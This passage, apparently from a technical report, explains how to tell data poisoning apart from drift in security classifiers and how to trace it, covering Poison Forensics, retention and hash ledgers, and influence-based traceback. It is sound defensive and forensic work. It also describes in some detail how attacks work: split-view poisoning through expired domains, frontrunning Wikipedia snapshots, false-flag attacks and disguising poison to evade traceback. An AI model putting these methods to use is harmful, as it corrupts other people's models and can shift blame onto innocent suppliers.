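Sometimes the company knows of one malicious input that the system missed, such as the connection through which the intruder got in. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of whether such an error came from poisoning, evasion or ordinary inaccuracy. The test needs the exact input, the model and all the training data, and it assumes that the attacker poisoned no more than half of that data.

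The test splits the training data into two groups according to how the examples affect the model's internal numbers. It then applies unlearning to each group in turn, altering the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used that group, and checks whether the error changes.

If the error came from poison, removing a group without the poison should leave it in place, because the poisoned examples are still there to sustain it. An evasion attack or an ordinary mistake depends on the exact shape of the learned boundary, and removing any large part of the data changes that shape. So if removing either group changes the model's verdict, the test concludes that poisoning was not the cause. (The same steps, repeated on smaller and smaller groups, make up a full traceback method.)

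Shan and colleagues tried the test on four kinds of evasion attack and on ordinary mistakes, using five datasets and 100 errors of each kind per dataset. The test attributed none of the 2,500 errors to poisoning. That is a strong result for a first check, although it covers only five classification tasks. They chose the ordinary mistakes at random, so the trials provide little evidence about errors caused by a batch of honest labelling mistakes. Such a batch could sustain an error just as poison does, so I expect the test would flag it as poisoning.

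An attacker can also exploit the test through what Shan and colleagues call a false flag attack, crafting an input whose misclassification leads the investigation to an innocent supplier's data. They expect this to be difficult, because the attacker needs access to the training data and has to solve a harder optimisation problem, but they did not try it. More simply, an attacker can submit poisoned data through a channel that the company associates with someone else. Shan and colleagues therefore want reliable records of where the data came from, and confirmation by a person, before anyone assigns blame.

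### Labels, sensors and new malware

Labelling mistakes are common, so finding some is weak evidence of an attack. An analyst may close a batch of alarms as harmless at the end of a shift, or a vendor may rename a category and cause the company's import script to misread it. In UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found 403 groups of records with identical measurements but conflicting labels, 1,828 records in all. Either some of those labels are wrong or the measurements are too coarse to separate attacks from harmless traffic.

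A changed sensor usually leaves a clearer pattern. If an update makes a network sensor report durations in milliseconds instead of seconds, the change begins on one date and affects every connection the sensor records, whether or not it resembles an attack. Staff can check for this by running the same recorded traffic through the old and new versions of the sensor's software.

A decline caused by new malware is harder to distinguish from one caused by poisoning, because malware developers are also trying to defeat detectors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functions, disguised code and adaptation to new environments as the main sources of drift. None of these requires access to training data.

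In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a malware classifier on data up to September 2019 and tested it on each of the next 12 months without retraining, so data that arrived later could not have poisoned it. Its F1 score still fell from 0.975 to 0.91.

| Month | Missed, families in the training data | Missed, new families | New families' share of malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.4% |
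| June 2020 | 4.8% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| July 2020 | 11.1% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| September 2020 | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% |

Across both columns, the missed-attack rate rose from about 5% to 17%. Around three-quarters of the misses in the final month came from families the classifier had trained on, so a growing failure on familiar malware does not by itself indicate poisoning. A model that never retrains is therefore a useful control. If the company's January model declines on recent attacks as much as the July model does, new attacks are enough to explain the decline.

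Automatic drift detectors don't show whether an attacker caused the decline. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors that look for changes in the data and need no labels. All three allowed less frequent retraining with little loss of accuracy. But poison changes the data too. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that an attacker can inject false drift in a stable period or during real drift, so evidence of real drift doesn't rule out an attack.

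*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) proposes three signs that an adversary caused drift: only the malicious examples change, the changes depend on the deployed model, and they make it perform worse. These signs fit evasion better than poisoning. If an attacker poisons a detector with unusual but harmless traffic, the harmless examples change, so the first sign is absent.

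### Which model to run in the meantime

The company must keep a detector running while it investigates. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied when to replace an intrusion detector with a retrained one, and found two ordinary reasons the retrained one can be worse.

Preprocessing, the step that puts measurements on a common scale before the model uses them, can cause a decline without an attacker. On one dataset, always installing new models that reused the original model's scaling lowered balanced accuracy by 5.0 points compared with never updating. When each new model calculated its own scaling, updating raised balanced accuracy by 1.0 point.

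The other is a shortage of training data, which lowered performance even without drift. New models trained on about a quarter as much data as the old one lost between 0.2 and 1.7 points, and training on equal amounts removed almost all of that loss. The company should check both before it suspects an attacker.

The study also tested a small check before each replacement. The old and new models classify 32 freshly labelled connections, and the new one goes into service only if it does better. The check recovered most of the loss when the new models had less training data than the old ones, but brought no average benefit when the amounts were equal. The study assumed honest data throughout and does not offer the check as a defence against poisoning. Only 16 of the 32 connections are attacks, so the check could easily miss that a new model no longer detects one attack method.

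Keeping the old model can also hurt accuracy. In one replay of real traffic, a model trained on Wednesday's data had a balanced accuracy of 52% on Friday's, barely better than guessing, and always updating raised that by 35 points. In two other replays, the old model stayed above 82%, and the 32-connection check did better than always updating. The company's January model still catches 88% of recent attacks, so running it for a few more weeks seems reasonable. The staff should keep testing it on new attacks, since its performance could decline quickly.

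### Official advice on fast and slow change

The NSA wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies. According to this guidance, a gradual change is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attack. The agencies reason that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly.

The first half of the rule is sensible as a guess about what is common, because drift affects almost every detector and no well-documented case shows a slow poisoning campaign succeeding. But a gradual poisoner chooses the pace so that the change looks like drift, so slowness is poor evidence against an attack.

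An abrupt decline can also happen without an attack. In the experiment by Saul and colleagues, the missed-attack rate on known families more than doubled between June and July without any poisoning. The agencies' own examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres and a merger that changes how staff use data, and either could cause an abrupt change.

A wrong diagnosis matters because the remedies for drift and poisoning conflict. The NSA and its partners recommend regular retraining on the latest data to address drift, but if those data are poisoned, retraining exposes the detector to more poison. They recommend removing suspicious or statistically unusual examples before training to address poisoning, but under drift those examples may be the new attacks the detector most needs to learn. Until the staff know more, they can store unusual examples separately without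 training on them or deleting them.

### Why data alone seldom prove intent

A malicious file that an analyst labels "harmless" by mistake can be identical to one that an attacker deliberately gets labelled "harmless". Both then have the same effect on the model, and every test described here relies on that effect. The tests can narrow down which data did the damage, but investigators have to look outside the training set to find out why those data were wrong.

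Some patterns make an attack a more likely explanation. The bad examples may all resemble one unusual method that an intruder later used, come from accounts created shortly beforehand, or stay just below the alarm threshold as it changes from week to week. The rarer poisoning is, the less such a finding should change the staff's minds.

Suppose that one slow decline in 50 comes from poisoning, though nobody knows the real figure. The staff find a pattern that is ten times as likely after poisoning as after an innocent decline. The odds of poisoning rise from 1:49 to 10:49, which is only a 17% chance. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 67%. But a leave-one-out result and the test by Shan and colleagues may both reflect the same group of examples, in which case they count as little more than one finding.

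More independent evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as login records, payment details for the accounts, or the intruder's own tools and messages. The company can stop using a harmful source without this evidence, since bad data do the same damage whatever the supplier intended, but it needs much more evidence before it accuses the supplier.

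## The records an investigation needs, and how they come to be missing

To retrain a detector without its March data, a company needs the data from every other month and a record of which examples arrived in March. It may have neither by the time it suspects poisoning, because a poisoned model can depend on thousands of examples that nobody had a reason to keep.

### What to keep, and why

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
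|---|---|
| The exact training data of every round | What did the detector learn from in March? |
| Each label, its author and any later change | Which person or program called this connection harmless? |
| The source, account and arrival time of each example | Who supplied the bad examples, and when did they start? |
| The order in which training used the examples, and the version each update started from | Could early poison have carried over into later rounds? |
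| Every model version, with its alarm threshold and preprocessing | When did the detector begin to miss this attack? |
| Training code, settings and random seeds | Can the staff rebuild the March model? |
| The detector's score for every input, including those it kept out of training | Did someone send traffic that crept towards the later attack? |

The order of the training examples matters because a neural network learns from them in small groups, and each group changes the model that the next group adjusts. To rebuild a model exactly, staff need the same examples in the same order. A random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, usually fixes that order along with the model's starting values.

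*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives a similar list for language models and adds the software libraries, the type of processor and its drivers, all of which can affect whether a rerun produces the same model. It records random seeds as hashes, short codes computed from the original values. A hash can confirm a seed that someone still has, but recovering a lost seed means trying possible values until one matches, so storing the seeds themselves is simpler.

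The detector's past scores are probably the easiest record to overlook. A log of alarms leaves out the connections that got through, which an investigator most wants to see. The examples the detector rejected are also useful, because they can show someone testing its limits, as the rejected junk traffic on the Abilene network would have done. The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to store suspicious data they find before ingestion. That makes sense for the training set, but an investigator would want a separate, locked copy.

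### How records disappear

Most losses come from routine deletion and overwriting. A company that trains on the latest four weeks of traffic has no everyday use for older data, so a script deletes it. Logs have their own retention limits, which often differ between systems in the same company. If a company retrains weekly and saves each new model over the old one, it loses a version every week.

The law requires organisations to delete some records. Traffic records contain network addresses and sometimes names, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than is necessary for the purpose it serves. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) designed a traceback method for models that several organisations train together. They assume that contributors may be unreachable when an investigation starts, or may have had to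 delete their data under privacy law.

Suppliers' records can be just as hard to get. A vendor may have closed, or it may update its feed in place and be unable to reproduce what it sent earlier. Some outside data never had proper records of where it came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found missing or ambiguous source information across widely used text collections.

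Preprocessing can destroy evidence even when the company keeps the result. A connection record may give the total amount of data sent, but nobody can rebuild the individual packets from it. A scaled value of 0.8 can't be converted back to the original measurement without the scale that produced it, which may change at every retraining. Adding up data from many sources hides which source sent what. In the F-Secure tests, for example, a company that had stored only the total counts could not have identified the computer that sent false counts.

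Removing duplicates can also destroy evidence. The NSA and its partners recommend it because repeated examples can skew a model. But a hundred near-identical files from a new account in one hour are a clue, so the company should record how many copies it removed, who sent them and when they arrived.

### Twelve weeks of poison, found in month six

Suppose an attacker poisons the company's detector from 5 January to 29 March and breaks in on 2 April. The company discovers the breach on 15 June. It trains the detector on the latest four weeks of data and deletes raw traffic and training data after 30 days. The table gives plausible retention limits for the company's other records.

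| Record | How long the company keeps it | What remains on 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Raw traffic and training data | 30 days | Data from 16 May onwards, with none of the original poison |
| Alarm log | 90 days | Alarms from 17 March onwards, covering the last 13 days of poisoning |
| Analysts' verdicts | One year | All of them, but mostly for connections that raised an alarm |
| Models | Current and previous versions | Two versions from June |
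| Vendor's feed | No dated copies | Whatever the vendor still has |
| Full backup from 31 March | One year | Training data for 1–31 March and the model in service on 2 April |

The company deleted the last poisoned example on 28 April, 48 days before it learned of the breach on 15 June. Even if it had discovered the poisoning on the last day of the attack, it would have had data from only 30 of the attack's 84 days. To still have all 84 days of data on 15 June, it would have needed to keep its data for at least 161 days, and longer to have clean data from before the attack for comparison. Keeping training data for a year seems a sensible target.

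Testing only the June models could mislead the investigators. If the company trains each model from scratch, the poisoned data has long since left the four-week window, and the June detector may catch the attack that the April version missed. The investigators might then conclude that the detector had worked properly and the intruder had got in some other way.

In this example, much of the investigation is possible only because of the backup. It contains the model that was running during the break-in and that model's whole training set, so the staff can test the model on the attack and retrain it with each data source left out in turn. But they can't tell when the decline began unless someone also kept an older model. Few companies would think of a routine backup as evidence about a machine-learning model, so it's worth talking early on to the people who run the backups.

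The first step after a serious alarm is to switch off automatic deletion. With a 30-day retention limit, the company loses a day of data for each day it waits. It should ask its vendors to switch off automatic deletion too.

### Evidence that changes at its source

Complete records don't help if they contain only the addresses of the training data. A training set for a phishing detector, for example, may list the web pages that criminals used without storing them. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that phishing sites often survive for less than 24 hours. Security companies also redirect some of them to harmless servers, so a later visitor may mistake the replacement page for the attack. In a check of 50 sites from datasets of phishing and spam messages, nearly all had become harmless. A detector trained on new downloads of such pages with their old labels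 will learn from harmless pages marked as attacks, even if nobody is trying to poison it.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets whose makers had published lists of web addresses with names or captions instead of the images themselves, usually because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Anyone who wanted the images had to download them from the original sites. Some of those sites' domain names had expired, so an attacker could buy one and serve any image at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and a later user see different content at the same address.

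At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, served no images from them, and counted the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen image in 60% of their attacks.

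Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this. They found no evidence of an attack, but what they could detect depended on which files had been saved. For an older dataset with 3.3 million images, they had the original files and could look for any change at all. For LAION-400M, nobody had saved the original files, so they had to compare numerical summaries of the images' content, which could have missed a small, deliberate change. By August 2022, about 183 million images had changed by this measure. They checked a few thousand of the affected domains and found many that still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale, but none that looked malicious.

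In the study's second attack, frontrunning, the attacker needs to control a page only briefly. Many language datasets use copies of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. At the time of the study, the copying of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and reached each article at about the same point in every run. An attacker could use the previous run to predict when the next one would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and vandalise the article just beforehand. Editors might soon undo the damage, but the published copy would still contain it.

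About a third of reversions took more than an hour. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from this and the timing errors that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Bans and limits on editing would probably have reduced that share. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

Frontrunning should be easier to investigate than split-view poisoning. Wikipedia keeps a public history with the exact time of each edit, so an investigator can compare the copy used in training with the edits made around that date. In split-view poisoning through an expired domain, the attacker controls the server and can put the original image back after the download, so only the copy that the victim downloaded would show what happened.

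### What dataset makers have done since

After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. A SHA-256 hash is a 32-byte code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A user can therefore compute the hash of each downloaded image and discard any image whose hash doesn't match the published one. The researchers also added this check, as an option, to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

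The hash check discards much of the data. Of the 3.3 million images in the older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode images, and either change alters the hash, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design poisoned images that still match.

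Storing the files is more dependable. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes an image collection whose makers keep their own archive, which they can do because they believe the images are free of copyright. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a collection of dog-waste photographs, identifies its data by addresses computed from the contents, so any change to the data produces a new address.

Some datasets are still distributed as lists of web addresses. *Theia* (2026) had to download the images for a dataset of disaster and accident photographs from such a list, and many of the addresses no longer worked. Its downloader rejected incomplete files and error pages served as images, but these checks don't establish that an image is the one the original annotators labelled.

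Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning weakness before the 2023 paper appeared. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners still listed Wikipedia's twice-monthly copies as vulnerable. They recommended copying articles in random order or holding each copy back while editors review it. Carlini and colleagues had estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

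### Dated copies and what they cost

Each time the company retrains its own detector, it should save a dated copy of the preprocessed training set, along with the model and the scaling it used. It should also store the full contents of anything it downloads from outside. The next table assumes a million connections a week, traffic averaging 20 megabits per second, and a 50-megabyte model.

| Record | Per week | Per year |
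|---|---|---|
| Raw traffic | 1.5 TB | 79 TB |
| Training records with labels and sources, 500 bytes each | 500 MB | 26 GB |
| Scores and verdicts, 50 bytes each | 50 MB | 2.6 GB |
| Hashes, 32 bytes each | 32 MB | 1.7 GB |
| The finished model | 50 MB | 2.6 GB |

Everything except the raw traffic comes to about 33 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The raw traffic takes up more than 2,000 times as much space. A 30-day limit may be reasonable for raw traffic, but there is little technical reason to apply it to the training records. The company needs to store each connection only once, as long as it saves a list of which connections each model used.

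### A history that nobody can quietly rewrite

Someone who can edit the training data can probably edit ordinary notes about it too. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. Each lasting change to an example becomes a new entry, signed by whoever made it. For one connection, the ledger might show that a particular sensor recorded it on 9 March, that it was labelled "harmless" because it raised no alarm, and that an analyst changed the label to "attack" three days later.

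Hashes make such a history hard to falsify. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with sound recordings, computes one hash from each example's identifier, label and files. It then builds a Merkle tree by combining the hashes in pairs, repeatedly, until a single hash represents the whole dataset. Changing one label changes the final hash, and the training program will not start if that hash is wrong. For a million examples, about 20 intermediate hashes are enough to prove that a particular example was in the set.

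*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies a similar idea to the training run. Each ledger entry lists the examples used in a step, the test results and a short code that fixes the state of the model. The program then computes

new hash = SHA-256(previous hash, new entry).

Anyone who alters an entry from March must recompute every later hash. Someone who controls the whole ledger could do that, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside party each week. This system's dataset hash covers document identifiers, so if those are only serial numbers, someone could change a document without changing the dataset hash. Using a hash of each document's contents as its identifier avoids this.

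Companies don't have to build all of this themselves. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system that trains a model and produces a signed "bill of materials", which lists what went into the model and includes hashes that others can check. The system currently handles tables and images, so it could suit a detector that works from connection records. Like *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, it uses in-toto, an open format for signed statements about how software was made.

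A company that buys its detector still has to decide how far to trust the vendor's records. In a scheme called proof of learning, the trainer saves intermediate models and the data used between them, and a checker reruns part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later research showing that a dishonest trainer can forge a passing record with less work than honest training takes. Proving that a vendor left data out of training is harder still. *Training Witnesses* (2026) says existing systems can usually prove only that training used certain data, not that it didn't, and proposes a way to prove both. The company would need the second kind of proof if the vendor said it had removed a suspect batch.

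### What a matching hash does not prove

A hash shows only that data have not changed since it was computed, so it can't reveal poisoning that happened earlier. If an attacker sends poisoned traffic on Monday and the company hashes it on Tuesday, the hash will still match in June. A wrong label would pass the same check if the company recorded it exactly as it was given.

Hashes would have exposed the relabelling of a network detector's stored examples, provided that the attacker couldn't also replace the hashes, but not the disguised malware that Dolejš and colleagues labelled "harmless" before it entered the training data. Outsiders mostly send data rather than edit the company's files, so hashes give little direct protection against gradual poisoning. In an investigation, they let staff rule out later tampering and concentrate on where the data came from.

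Signatures have a similar limit. A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but that person may have stolen the key or signed bad data in good faith. The NSA and its partners likewise say that content credentials, which are signed labels describing a file's origin and edits, help people judge whether a file is authentic but don't show that its content is true.

### Keeping evidence while deleting personal data

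A ledger that keeps everything conflicts with a duty to delete data. The NSA and its partners accept that organisations may need to remove older material, but give no retention periods. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed period for security data either. A company that wants to keep training records for a year should write down why it needs them, limit who can read them, and get legal advice before a breach happens.

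A company can partly solve this problem by keeping personal data out of the ledger. The ledger holds the source, date, label and a hash, while the connection record sits in a separate store that the company can erase. A plain hash of an IPv4 network address would give little privacy, because a computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses. The company should mix a secret random value into each hash and destroy that value along with the record. After deletion, the ledger could still show that 400 examples from one account arrived in a single week, but nobody could use them to retrain the model.

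Rose and colleagues offer a way to keep more records of training. An example's gradient describes how that example pushes the model's internal numbers during training. Their system calculates gradients for the last one or two layers of the network at selected moments in training, then compresses each gradient to as few as 8 or 64 numbers. Investigators can later compare these summaries with the gradient of a missed attack, even if the original examples are gone.

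The summaries are much smaller than full gradients, but they can be larger than the training data. For a collection of 600,000 Windows files, saving 64 numbers per file at 20 points in training takes about 3.1 GB, against 5.6 GB for the measurements the model learned from. For 50,000 small photographs, with 50 saving points, the summaries take about 640 MB, roughly four times as much as the photographs. These estimates allow four bytes per number and leave out the saved models. In the running example, each connection is used in four weekly retrainings and needs new summaries each time. With 20 saving points, the summaries and part-trained models would take up about 1.1 TB a year.

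The summaries may not settle the legal problem, because each one comes from a single example and a regulator might still treat it as personal data. Rose and colleagues protect the summaries by splitting them cryptographically between several parties, and a company that stored them on an ordinary server would lose that protection. The company also has to choose the saving points before it knows what an attack will look like, and it can't calculate summaries for data it has already deleted.

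## Tracing an error back to the training data

The backup from 31 March contains the detector that missed the break-in and all its training data, about four million connections. Retraining the detector with one source left out at a time may show that the harmful data came from the company's own traffic, but that still leaves millions of connections to search. Traceback is meant to find the individual harmful examples.

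Retraining the detector once for each connection, with only that connection left out, would take more than 450 years at an hour per model. It would probably fail anyway, because poisoned examples usually work as a group. If 1,000 of them train the detector to let an attack through, removing one leaves 999 with the same effect.

### Removing groups and replaying the error

Poison Forensics, the method that Shan and colleagues developed, therefore searches for whole groups of examples. It extends their test of a single error by repeating the splitting and unlearning on smaller and smaller groups, in five steps:

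1. For each training example, calculate how the model's internal numbers would change if the model began to forget it.
2. Sort the examples into two groups, so that examples with similar effects end up together.
3. Unlearn one group approximately. This means training the model a little further, so that it gives every possible answer equal probability on that group's examples but still gives the original labels on the rest.
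4. Show the altered model the missed attack again. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, set the group aside as innocent.
5. Split the remaining examples into two groups and repeat. When no further group qualifies as innocent, the remaining examples are the suspected poison.

The condition in step 4 is

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y).

Here x is the missed attack, y is the wrong answer ("harmless"), F is the original model, and F⁻ is the model after unlearning the group. The loss ℓ is near zero when a model gives an answer a high probability, and it grows as the probability falls. A group is therefore innocent if the loss on the wrong answer does not rise without it. (A sentence beside the formula in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula agrees with the results.)

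In a simple test on photographs, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of roughly 91% before any unlearning, 98% after unlearning an innocent group of training data, and 0.1% after unlearning the poisoned group. The corresponding average losses were 0.09, 0.02 and 6.91. Unlearning the innocent group made the model more confident in its mistake because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data.

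That backdoor took about three rounds of splitting to trace, and a clean-label attack on the same photographs took about eleven.

### Results on images and malware

Shan and colleagues tested the method on six attacks and five datasets, with 1,000 errors for each combination in the table. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the method flags.

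| Attack | What the attacker plants | Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | A yellow square, with wrong labels | 50,000 small photographs | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNet | The same | 1.3 million photographs | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | A computed pattern, with wrong labels | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Physical backdoor | Real eyeglasses, with wrong labels | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% |
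| Bullseye Polytope | Tiny image changes, with correct labels | 50,000 small photographs | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | The same | 1.3 million photographs | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Tiny image changes, with correct labels | 50,000 small photographs | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | The same | 1.3 million photographs | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| Malware backdoor | Chosen values for 128 file features, with correct labels | 600,000 Windows files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

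If an attacker had planted 1,000 poisoned files in the malware collection, the company would find 982 of them at these rates and wrongly flag about eight innocent ones. It should therefore look at where most of the flagged files came from rather than at any single file.

The poison that the method missed seems to have done little harm. In the eyeglasses test, removing the missed photographs before training lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs lowered it by 1.02 points.

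Two older tools for finding backdoors also did well on the yellow-square and Trojan attacks, but on the malware, one had a precision of 2% and the other found nothing. The company may therefore learn little about how a tool handles security data from its success with visible image triggers.

The traceback took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The longest run involved 2.6 million faces, and splitting the work across five machines cut that run to 50 minutes. The company's four million connection records should therefore be manageable.

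In the three attacks with wrong labels, the poison made up 10% of the training data by default, far more than most outsiders could supply. The attacks with correct labels used fewer poisoned examples, and precision stayed high, so the good results don't depend entirely on large amounts of poison.

### Disguising the poison

An attacker who knows about Poison Forensics might try to make the poison affect the model in the same way as innocent data, so that Poison Forensics groups the two together. Shan and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the training data, the model and the traceback method. The table shows the results for the Trojan attack. The distance measures how much the poison's effect on the model differs from that of the nearest innocent examples.

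| Distance from innocent data | Attack success | Traceback precision | Traceback recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 290 | 89.5% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 185 | 64.3% | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| 110 | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| 59 | 0% | – | – |

Disguising the poison sharply reduced the attack's success rate before it did much harm to the traceback's accuracy. This makes sense because poison has to change the model in ways that clean data do not. A success rate of 28% could still be enough for an intruder who can try several times, but the traceback remained accurate at that rate.

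Another tactic was to add harmless "helper" examples to fill the gap between the poisoned and innocent groups. With 10,000 helpers, the Trojan attack's success rate fell to 21% and the traceback's precision fell to 94.1%. With 15,000, the attack stopped working. Splitting the poison into two clusters or combining two triggers in one input did not help the attacker much either.

Most of these tests left out the malware backdoor because its trigger consists of fixed features that the attacker could not easily adjust. The evidence that the method resists evasion therefore comes mainly from images.

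Rose and colleagues later found a better attack on methods that rely on approximate unlearning. Their attacker gives the poisoned examples a mixture of labels, so the model learns to make uncertain predictions on inputs with the trigger. Unlearning also makes predictions uncertain, so removing the poison changes little. In a stronger version, the backdoor makes the model assign each class of image to a different wrong class. This attack depends on the model classifying ordinary images correctly, so unlearning innocent data can also disrupt it and make innocent suppliers look guilty.

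They tested this on a method that unlearns one supplier's data at a time, with one malicious supplier among ten. The method ranks the suppliers by suspicion, and its score is the average of 1 divided by the malicious supplier's rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.29. Against the stronger attack, the method scored 0.32, hardly better than guessing. The test did not involve Poison Forensics, but Rose and colleagues argue that its unlearning step has the same kind of weakness. A method that withstands the evasions its designers anticipated may still fail against new ones.

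### Scoring one example at a time

Other methods give each training example a score for its part in an error. The classic approach uses influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. An influence function estimates how much the loss on one prediction would change if a training example had been absent, without retraining the model. Apart from its sign, which varies by convention, the estimate is

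(1/n) × (gradient of the error) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the training example),

where n is the number of training examples and the gradients are those of the loss. H describes how the gradients change as the model's internal numbers change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is generally true of neural networks, and H is enormous for a large network. When Shan and colleagues used influence functions to trace the yellow-square backdoor in small photographs, precision and recall were both below 69%. On the collection of 1.3 million photographs, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

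TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids H by using several versions of the model saved during training. For each version, it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the error's gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the example also pushes the model towards the error. TracIn adds up the dot products, giving more weight to versions saved when the learning rate was higher.

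Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found a flaw that TracIn shares with influence functions. When a model has learned an example well, the example's loss is low and its gradient is small, so these methods give it a low score. Poison can be easy to learn, especially if every poisoned example contains the same trigger, so the most important examples may get low scores.

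Their correction divides by the lengths of the gradients, so that only direction counts. The resulting score, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), is

GAS = Σ (learning rate × (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)),

where a is the gradient of the training example, b is the gradient of the error, and the sum runs over the saved versions of the model.

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, and the gradient of the missed attack is (3, 4). A hard ordinary example has the gradient (4, −1), and a well-learned poisoned example has (0.03, 0.04). Their dot products with the missed attack's gradient are 8 and 0.25, so TracIn would wrongly rank the ordinary example first. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of its two gradients gives scores of 0.39 for the ordinary example and 1.00 for the poisoned one, which puts the poisoned example first.

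Hammoudeh and Lowd report that GAS found up to 100% of the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones. They tested it on images, text and speech, and against an attacker who designed the poison to evade it. The 100% figure describes the best cases, and an investigator can't know in advance whether a new case will be one of them.

GAS can also help find the attacker's target. A small amount of poison has to be very influential to change a prediction, so a targeted input should have an unusual number of highly influential training examples. FIT, a tool built on GAS, checks a list of inputs for this pattern. The company could run it on every connection to a sensitive server during March without knowing which were attacks.

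### Altering the error to expose the poison

Influence scores can still be too noisy to separate poisoned data from clean data. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines how the scores change when the investigator alters the misclassified input.

The researchers begin with one image that the model got wrong because of poisoning, and calculate how much each training example influenced that error. They then give the image a random label, or blur, rotate or recolour it, and recalculate the influence scores. The alteration breaks the connection between the image and the poison, so the poisoned examples lose influence. In a test with 125 poisoned images out of 50,000, the scores of all the poisoned examples fell after each alteration shown in the paper, while those of the clean examples showed no clear trend.

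Some clean examples also lose a lot of influence after a particular alteration. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with many alterations and flag only the examples whose scores fall sharply in nearly all of them. A clean example's score might fall sharply after one or two alterations by chance, but it is unlikely to do so after nearly all of them.

The experiments covered three attacks, including the yellow-square type and Witches' Brew, and compared the method with five other ways of finding poison. Removing the examples the method flagged gave the best result in every setting. High recall is important because, in earlier work the paper cites, retraining without a random half of the poison failed to remove even a simple backdoor.

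All of these tests used images. Blurring and rotation don't apply to connection records, so the company would need other alterations that break a planted pattern but leave the records plausible. Small changes to a connection's duration or data volume might work, but they would need testing.

### Tracing suppliers whose data are private

Sometimes an investigator is not allowed to see the training data. Several hospitals or banks, for example, might want to train a shared detector without showing one another their records. They can split their data cryptographically among several servers, which train the model together although none of them can read the data. The investigator then tries to find out which hospital or bank supplied the data that caused an error, rather than which record caused it.

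UTrace, the system by Rose and colleagues whose compressed gradients can be kept after the original data is gone, uses GAS for this purpose. It scores each of a supplier's examples against the error, then averages the k highest scores to get the supplier's score.

Averaging only the highest scores prevents a supplier from hiding a little poison among a lot of good data. Suppose a supplier has 5,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The average over all 5,000 is 0.108, which is too low to look suspicious. The average of the top 32 is 0.9. Rose and colleagues averaged the top 32 scores for photographs and the top 128 for malware, and found that averaging the wrong number of scores can weaken the results considerably.

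UTrace can rank the suppliers by suspicion score or flag those whose scores pass a threshold. To set the threshold, Rose and colleagues trained clean models and chose a level at which UTrace would wrongly flag a supplier about once in 1,000 times. The next table shows how many malicious suppliers UTrace flagged in tests with ten suppliers and small photographs.

| Attack | One malicious supplier | Four malicious suppliers |
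|---|---|---|
| BadNet backdoor | 99.8% | 95.5% |
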